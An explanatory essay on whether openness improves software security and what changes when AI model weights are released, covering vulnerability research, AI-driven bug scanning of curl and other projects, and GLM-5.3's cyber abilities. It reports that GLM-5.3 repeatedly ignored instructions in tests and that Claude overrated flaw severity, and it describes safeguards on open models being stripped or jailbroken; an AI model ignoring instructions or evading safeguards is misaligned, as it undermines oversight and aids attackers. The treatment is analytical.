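In one of the most careful direct comparisons, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared the entries for eight open and nine closed packages in the US government's vulnerability database. The packages were of similar kinds, such as browsers, operating systems and databases. The two groups did not differ significantly in the severity of their flaws. How reliably a package was patched depended on the policy of the company or project, not on whether its source was open. For most of the packages, people kept finding new flaws at a fairly steady rate, so they were evidently not running out of flaws to find.

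A study like this can count only flaws that people have found and published. A program that few people examine may have no recorded flaws, and a company can fix its closed code without telling anyone. Schryen's results are evidence against a large, general security advantage for either open or closed code, but a moderate one could exist without showing in the data.

In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined whether code that more people work on has fewer flaws. In a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files changed by fewer developers. This doesn't refute the many-eyes argument, because those developers were writing the code as well as reading it, and important, complicated files tend to have both more developers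 and more mistakes.

Meneely and a larger group therefore studied reviewers in 2014, using about 159,000 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing security flaws. These are correlations, and managers may send risky code to more reviewers. Still, the two results together suggest that reviewers' skill matters more than their number, which is consistent with a reviewer having missed Heartbleed.

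Flaws in open code can also last a long time. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated that vulnerabilities in a group of large open projects lasted more than four years on average, ranging from about two years in Chromium, which Google funds, to about seven in OpenSSL. Frank Li and Vern Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open projects and found that people who watch a project's public repository can often see a fix weeks or months before it is officially announced. An attacker who does so gets the head start that worried Rescorla.

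### AI reviewers and the repair backlog

All of this research was done when reading code was slow and expensive, before AI models made it cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar models. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) writes for the Linux Foundation that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. He hopes AI will take over work that has been "a thankless task" for maintainers.

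Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. The May figures come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the updated dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
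| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Finding flaws is clearly no longer the difficulty. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 94% of them. That rate somewhat overstates the model's performance, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The model also overstated the flaws' severity. In Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which compared findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

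Maintainers are far behind on repairs. They had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, and some had asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. Patrick Garrity, the researcher at the security company VulnCheck who compared the ratings, counts only 217 fixes, the number marked in Anthropic's detailed ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers, and that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But even by Anthropic's higher count of fixes, nearly 4,500 reported flaws have no known patch.

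Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Anthropic reported that business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and explained the difference by saying that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But Firefox is also open source, and Mozilla, which pays people to work on it, fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Speed seems to depend mainly on whether a project has paid staff, which open licensing neither provides nor prevents.

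A repair can also fail to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have made in the main version of a program but not in the releases people run. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find. Companies have begun to sell a solution. Red Hat's Lightwell service adds repairs to older versions and had fixed 400 flaws by October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

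But the public may get these repairs late. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes how the security company Chainguard gives paying members repaired versions before the flaw becomes public, because attackers can work backwards from a published patch to a working attack within hours. Red Hat promises to offer its fixes to the original projects as well, but Saini notes that no vendor publishes how long the public waits or what share of the fixes it ever receives. If the wait is long, the code is still open, but only paying customers get timely fixes.

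### Five claimed flaws in curl

The well-run open-source project curl shows what these totals mean for a maintainer. Its program transfers data and has more than 20 billion installed copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published the results of a Mythos Preview scan of its 178,000 lines of code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour already explained in the documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms.

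Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. His evidence for that is thin, because curl was already very clean when Mythos examined it. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had found the easy bugs and prompted 200 to 300 fixes, about a dozen of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not dismiss AI review in general, and warned that projects that don't use it are leaving their flaws for attackers to find.

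Curl still had flaws after the scan. AISLE (2026), which sells one of the competing tools, reports that the announcement prompted a wave of research and that the next release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. In August, Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security found nothing more in curl. Within days, AISLE's tool found six more vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE chose a flattering comparison, but the pattern matches one Anderson described, in which a program looks reliable after one person has tested it at length and then shows several faults as soon as a second person tries. This is an argument for openness, because anyone with a new tool can run it on curl without asking permission.

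In November Anthropic sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, this time at the project's request. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were real, all of low severity, while 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. An attacker can move on from a mistake like that and try something else, but a maintainer has to read every report closely enough to catch it.

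curl had by then received around ten new reports a day for part of October. Reports are easy to generate but hard to process and rarely contain fixes, as Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, told a technical meeting. He rejects the advice to ignore them, because most are accurate. The project instead decided to handle all but its most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity, and that the maintainers saw no way to avoid it. Even a project that believes in openness for security had been keeping its unrepaired flaws private, and it gave up some of that secrecy because it was short of labour.

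### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, a company that makes appointment-scheduling software, came to the opposite decision. In April 2026 it moved its main product from an open-source licence to a proprietary one because AI had made it so easy to search public code for flaws. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open code to handing out the blueprint of a bank vault. According to Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, the company also quoted the head of a security company, who claimed that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit. Many Slashdot commenters called the security argument a pretext for abandoning open source, and one suspected that Cal.com was afraid of competitors copying its product. Pumfleet said the decision was entirely about security, and Cal.com left a separate version, Cal.diy, open for hobbyists.

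The claim about exploitation is in effect an estimate of Anderson's λ, and in his model a high λ does not by itself favour secrecy. But AI has weakened one of his supporting arguments. He could disregard a company's review of its own source because paid testers were few, and a company can now run AI reviewers on its private code continuously. In the earlier example, with λ = 5 and a million hours of outside testing, an attacker without the source would need 6 million hours if the company did the equivalent of a million hours with the source instead of 10,000. If the code were open and everyone did the same amount of work, the attacker would need 2 million. A closed program can therefore be much more secure than an open one, provided its owner does the reviewing.

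Supporters of openness reply that outsiders will add to that work. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which does not mention Cal.com, argues that an open community can share the work of detecting flaws, verifying them, coordinating a response and distributing patches, while a company with closed code has to do it all itself. Hugging Face makes money from open models, but the economic argument is sound, because companies that depend on the same program can split the cost of reviewing it as well as writing it. In the example, the open program matches the closed one if publication triples the total amount of review.

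How likely that is depends on who uses the code. Thousands of companies need curl to be secure, and several AI firms have scanned it for free. Cal.com is the main user of its own product and would probably have to pay for most of the review itself. Hugging Face also points out that AI is getting better at analysing compiled programs without their source, which lowers λ for software that customers install. This matters less for software that a company runs on its own servers, because outsiders may never get a copy.

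Sharing the detection work does not clear the backlog of repairs either. Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone depended on attackers being unlikely to find the same ones, which is becoming less plausible. Stenberg receives duplicate reports from people who run the same tools, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A second person is therefore more likely than before to find an unrepaired flaw in public code, and may not report it. Cal.com had good reason to worry about this, but closing the code does not hide flaws that its product still shares with the old public version.

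Anderson wanted researchers to study a program that had split into open and closed versions and compare how the two improved. Cal.com and Cal.diy are now such a pair, but an imperfect one, because the closed version holds all the customers' data and attackers will target it for that reason.

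## What changes when model weights are released instead of code

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that open models are safer than closed ones, comparing them to Linux. Even for software, openness improves security only if skilled people read the code and someone fixes the flaws. Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison, since anyone can test an open model for bias or dangerous answers, but they point out that outsiders have much less to work with than they do with open-source software. A model's developer also has fewer options than a programmer when something goes wrong after release.

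### Reading, repairing and recalling

A programmer who distrusts an open-source program can follow its code line by line, as Andres Freund did when he traced a half-second delay to the XZ backdoor. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI launched in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters. A reader can learn almost nothing from a single parameter, and most behaviours depend on a great many of them at once. Researchers can find out some things by experimenting on the weights, but nobody can review a model as curl's maintainers review a patch. Nobel and colleagues give the example of chatbots that overuse the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing that text.

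This also makes it harder to improve a model through patches, as people do with open-source software. People who can't predict how a change to the weights will affect the rest of a model can't confidently offer it as an improvement. They also can't fully fork the model, because taking it in a new direction may require the original data. Nobel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that outsiders can tinker with an open-weight model but depend on its developer for any substantial advance.

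GLM-5.3 suggests that the effect of further training on released models has been underestimated. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. That training raised the score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.AI had already released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, so another company with enough money and skill could have tried the same thing. Safety tests at the time of release therefore don't establish an upper limit on what people may later train a model to do.

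Flaws in released weights are also harder to fix than flaws in code. The fix for Heartbleed took a few lines, but a model has no faulty line to replace. The developer usually has to train the model further and publish a new version, and the old copies still work. Old copies of software also stay in use, but the owner of an unpatched server is the likely victim and so has a reason to update. If a model complies with too many criminal requests, criminals would have to install the safer version themselves, and they prefer the old one. A new version can therefore protect honest users from accidents, but it does very little to prevent misuse.

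The developer of a closed model that turns out to be dangerous can add a filter, ban users or shut the service down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in July 2026 that a developer who publishes weights loses these options permanently. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in one month, and although some people will have downloaded it more than once, nobody could collect all those copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes how users benefit from this permanence, because no provider can change or discontinue their model.

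Published source code is as hard to recall as published weights, but programmers mostly know what their program does, while a model's developer may discover its abilities only after training it. GLM-5.3's developer, for example, reported in the model card that the model's skill at attacking software grew "faster than we expected". Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues for open release but concedes that if a model's dangerous abilities come to light afterwards, it may be impossible to withdraw.

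### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who has the weights can change them, and that includes undoing the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of doing this at under $200 in 2024, and Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Most people who want an altered model don't have to make it themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Filters and account bans can't prevent this, because they run on the developer's computers and don't come with the download.

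Releasing weights makes some safety tests easy to misread. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI measured only resistance to cleverly worded requests, and added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it does on that test. Refusals may still put off a casual user or stop a chatbot from giving a teenager dangerous advice, but they are much weaker protection against someone who plans ahead.

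### Protections built in during training

When a model refuses to explain something, the information is usually still in its weights, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data before training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

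The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 2,500 books' worth of relevant text. That was more than ten times what earlier protections, added after training, had withstood. But filtering removed the facts without removing the ability to reason about them, so a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of it, for example through a search tool.

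Filtering also depends on recognising dangerous text, and a filter for trillions of words will make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that is less affected by these mistakes. Normally each piece of training text adjusts parameters throughout the model. In this method, text labelled as dangerous can adjust only a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. What the model learns from dangerous text that the labels miss also tends to end up mostly in the reserved set, because the model already stores related knowledge there.

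Researchers tested a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for that knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. A developer could in principle keep the complete model for vetted biologists and publish the version without the biology.

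Both results come from models far smaller than the ones that worry governments. GLM-5.3 has over 100 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models and about 3,000 times as many as the one trained on Wikipedia. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might do more damage. Petropoulos and colleagues note that critics have found such techniques either easy to get around or harmful to useful abilities, though they think it is far too early to abandon them.

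A developer can leave most of what is known about dangerous pathogens out of a model and still sell a good coding assistant. The ability to attack software is harder to leave out, because finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug. GLM-5.3 improved at coding and at attacking software together, and nobody has shown how to remove the second ability and keep the first. Until someone does, defenders depend heavily on getting powerful models before attackers can download equally capable ones.

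### How much time defenders have

AISI measured how long that head start lasts. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. One part of the testing had 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

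The other part used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The one AISI describes in detail simulates an attack on a company that takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
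| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was already behind the frontier then, yet V4-Pro did worse on the network. The lag is probably shrinking, but the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

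AISI gives reasons why the true lag could be shorter or longer. Its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalled partway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or had failed to keep track of a long task. The results apply only to cyberattacks, and the lag in other abilities may differ.

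A model's price matters to an attacker as well as its skill. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open-weight V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker who waits five months for an open-weight model may therefore afford many more attempts.

The lag between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability helps defenders because they can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone else has a similar tool. Suppose a group of hospitals needs eight months to find the flaws in its software, repair them and install the repairs. If the lag is ten months, the group finishes two months early. If the lag falls to six months, attackers have two months to use the new tool on unrepaired systems. The lag helps the hospitals only if they have access to the closed model from the start.

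Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, was an attempt to use this time. Less than five months later, Z.AI published a model with comparable attack skills. In November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch, so the head start was far too short to fix them.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so this estimate would not put the two models level. By this measure, the lag did not shrink after AISI's tests, although it is still shorter than the time the repair work has taken.

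### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In a post quoted by traeai, the company said these abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks". Before the release, selected security partners would test the model while Z.AI strengthened its safeguards.

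The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could already use the model through subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users. A company can enforce such a limit on its own service but not on a downloaded copy, and Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

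Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. He saw the delay as a sign that risk management in China was maturing.

Z.AI had published the weights by early September. On 29 September Anthropic released its own tests, described in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Vonk gives the main figures. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build complete attacks on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 managed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed none. The two-point gap between the leaders is too small to rank them, but the improvement over GLM-5.2 is harder to dismiss.

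Anthropic's staff also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.AI had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", though they said defenders could benefit from it too. Anthropic sells closed models and gains from this comparison, but other testers support its findings about the model's abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which raises concerns about accidents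 as well as misuse.

Z.AI nevertheless presented the release as a safety measure, writing that an open world needs "an open shield". It reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But Z.AI had found those flaws with models on its own computers, and it could offer the scans without publishing any weights. Defenders do benefit from having the weights, for example because they can work privately and without a provider's refusals. Publishing the weights would be justified only if such benefits outweighed the help it gives attackers.

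Z.AI had no apparent reason except safety to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, so safety was the primary rationale for the delay. Z.AI would probably have released the weights even without the defensive benefits, since it routinely publishes its models and coding is the first selling point on GLM-5.3's model card.

The two weeks, though, lengthened a lag of 4 to 7 months by only about a tenth. The security partners might have repaired some important flaws in that time, and the evaluation might have uncovered a reason to cancel the release. But Z.AI had given an approximate release date before the evaluation was finished, so it apparently did not expect to cancel. Its model card gives scores on more than a dozen benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation. Anthropic later got past the safeguards easily, so the two weeks seem to have done little to strengthen them.

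### Harm compared with what

Releasing a model that can help with cyberattacks may not make the world more dangerous, because attackers may already have something just as good. This is why people argue about marginal risk, which counts only the harm that a release adds. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss before publishing the weights. It trained versions of the model to do malicious tasks, tested them, and concluded that they posed no greater danger than existing models.

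Testing a model in its most dangerous form is sensible, since somebody else will probably create it anyway. The weakness, Petropoulos and colleagues argue, is that the standard of comparison rises with each release. Suppose we could score a model's usefulness to attackers, and the best available model scores 50. If every developer may publish a model that adds up to 5 points, the best available model could score 80 after six releases, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own release added very little.

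The marginal risk of an open-weight model depends on what attackers can actually use, so a comparison with closed models should count the closed models' safeguards and assume that the open-weight model's have been removed. Suppose a closed model would score 80 without its safeguards, but with them it gives attackers only 55 points' worth of help, and nothing else available gives them more. An open-weight model that scores 75 looks weaker than the closed one, but it gives attackers 20 points' more help than they had before.

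Two developers about to publish equally dangerous models can also use each other as an excuse, each saying that its own release makes no difference because the other's is coming. Either release would be enough to cause the harm, so the removal test gives the wrong answer here, as it did for the laboratory with two sufficient reasons to publish. This is a practical worry, since within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

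GLM-5.3 probably did add to what open-weight models could do. The leading open-weight model in July was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and American and British government testers examined it together. CAISI reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But that score includes partial progress, and Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm about open models may be exaggerated. Anthropic's results weaken that argument because they show GLM-5.3 building complete attacks only weeks later, though the two teams may have run their tests differently.

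It is much less clear what attackers have done with GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no records with its developer, and victims may never learn which model was involved.

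Brooks had argued a year earlier that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, and that there was little evidence that open ones had raised the risk of catastrophe. The first claim now looks weak for cyberattacks, but his argument that protection need not come from the model's developer alone has held up better. Whichever model a criminal uses, software companies can repair flaws, banks can block suspicious payments, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying.

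Defenders of open models also question how much control a closed developer has. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", partly because nobody could revoke access to it. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) replies that revoking access affects only a company's own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He adds that two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and that many of the companies publishing the strongest ones are outside Washington's reach. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to over-restrict open models.

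The claim about customers is too strong. In November 2025 Anthropic reported banning accounts that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used to attack about thirty organisations with its Claude Code service. Those attackers were customers, and Anthropic learned of the campaign because they were using its service. The two million models are also less relevant than they sound. Many of them run on a laptop, but these small models are far less capable than GLM-5.3, which takes up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

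Krikorian is right that a ban achieves little once an equally good model can be downloaded, because the banned user can switch to it. Until then, anyone who wants the newest abilities has to get them from a company that can watch for misuse and close their account. By AISI's measurements, that period lasts about four to seven months.

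## How open release speeds up AI development

The developers of the strongest open-weight models are only months behind the closed leaders, although most have far less money. Open release helps them keep up by letting them build on models they could not have paid to train and copy methods that others found through expensive experiments. It is harder to tell whether openness also makes the best models arrive sooner.

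### Sharing one training run

Developers train a model in stages, and the early stages usually cost the most. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $5.576 million for the computing used to train R1's base model and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

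Suppose ten groups each want a reasoning model for a different field, at those prices.

| | Each group trains its own | All ten adapt one shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | $55.76 million | $5.58 million |
| Reinforcement learning | $2.94 million | $2.94 million |
| Total | $58.70 million | $8.52 million |

Sharing cuts the total cost by about 85%. The saving grows with the number of groups, since each additional group adds $294,000 instead of $5.87 million.

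Most of the ten groups, though, would probably never have trained their own base model. If only two would have, they would have spent $11.7 million in total. Sharing would then save $3.2 million, and its main effect would be to give eight more groups a model. The saving could be larger if base models cost more than estimated. The estimates exclude earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubt that DeepSeek's training was as cheap as the company reported. A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model offers part of the same saving, but it decides what they may do and can end the arrangement.

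### Copying a published method

Outsiders can also copy the recipe and train a model of their own. The best-documented Chinese example is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek published in 2024. Developers had commonly trained a second network, called a critic and often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer was likely to score. GRPO does without the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is compared with the rest of the group:

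advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The developer saves the memory and computing that a critic would need.

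Mistral used a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO for its reasoning model Magistral in 2025, and Ai2 built on GRPO for Olmo 3. Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for text it has already processed, for Kimi K2. None of the three needed DeepSeek's weights, because its papers gave them enough to work from.

A method can also improve as it passes from one group to the next. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, posted a training method called Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for very large models, and Z.AI then used it for GLM-4.5. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, estimates that Muon roughly halves the computing needed for training.

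Secrecy delays copying but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, the first of the reasoning models, yet several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Once rivals know that something works, they know where to focus their effort. Publication therefore saves followers some months of trial and error on a method like GRPO, but many of them would have worked it out anyway.

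### Cheaper tools and specialised versions

Running a model costs money every time someone uses it, and outsiders have done much to lower that cost. A computer serving many users has to store intermediate results for each conversation. Older software reserved enough memory for the longest reply each user might receive and wasted most of it. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released vLLM, an open-source program that assigns memory in small blocks as a conversation grows. In their tests, which they could run because the models' weights were openly available, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best existing systems without making users wait longer.

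The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for openness, cites Mozilla's figure that the cost of running open models has fallen six- to fiftyfold in three years. Better chips and smaller models account for some of that drop, so the figure doesn't measure what outsiders contributed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less.

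Other people change the model itself. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has counted more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that developers were adding about 200 a day. Many of these are compressed copies or small add-ons, so the count is better evidence of use than of improvement. A better sign of commercial value comes from the hosting company Fireworks, which says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' private data, although it sells that service and has reason to advertise its popularity.

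### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used R1 to generate solutions and trained smaller models on them, including several from the Qwen2.5 family, whose weights Alibaba had openly released.

Larger models scored higher. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The distilled Qwen version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the 7-billion version 55.5% and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, 28.9%. The gap was narrower on MATH, an easier set of problems, where the smallest model scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%, so the MATH results alone would overstate how much of R1's ability distillation transferred.

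Epoch AI concludes that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, probably lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. It also needs surprisingly little data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

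If Anthropic is right, these companies distilled a closed model, so distillation does not depend on anyone releasing weights. Open weights do make it easier, because the developer of a closed model can ban accounts or keep its best model from the public, while anyone who has downloaded a model can query it without limit and see the probability it assigns to every possible next word. But the most capable models are closed, and a company trying to catch up would rather distill those.

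### Pressure on prices

DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. A closed company could also have undercut OpenAI, but because R1 is open, any company with suitable computers can serve it. That competition keeps DeepSeek from later raising the price far above the cost of renting those computers.

An open release can lead rivals to open models of their own. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes that American laboratories did so after DeepSeek released R1, and the Chinese company Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

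The effect on closed developers' prices is less clear. The software company Vercel sells a gateway that businesses use to send requests to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) reports that the price per token of closed frontier models rose by about 12% in June, while customers were sending more routine work to open models. Some of that rise may come from customers choosing more expensive models, but it gives little sign that closed developers were cutting prices to compete.

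Open models can cost more to use than some closed ones. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Running the testing firm Artificial Analysis's full set of evaluations cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same evaluations cost $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed model that performed slightly worse than K3.

Between 15 and 17 July, around K3's release, Z.AI's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%. Futures linked to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%. These movements are hard to interpret because semiconductor shares fell generally, fighting between the United States and Iran resumed, and the futures were thinly traded. Still, investors seem to have thought a strong open model threatened other Chinese laboratories more than the leading American ones. This makes sense if customers pay the American laboratories for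 reliability, support and connected products as well as for the model.

### What comes back to the releaser

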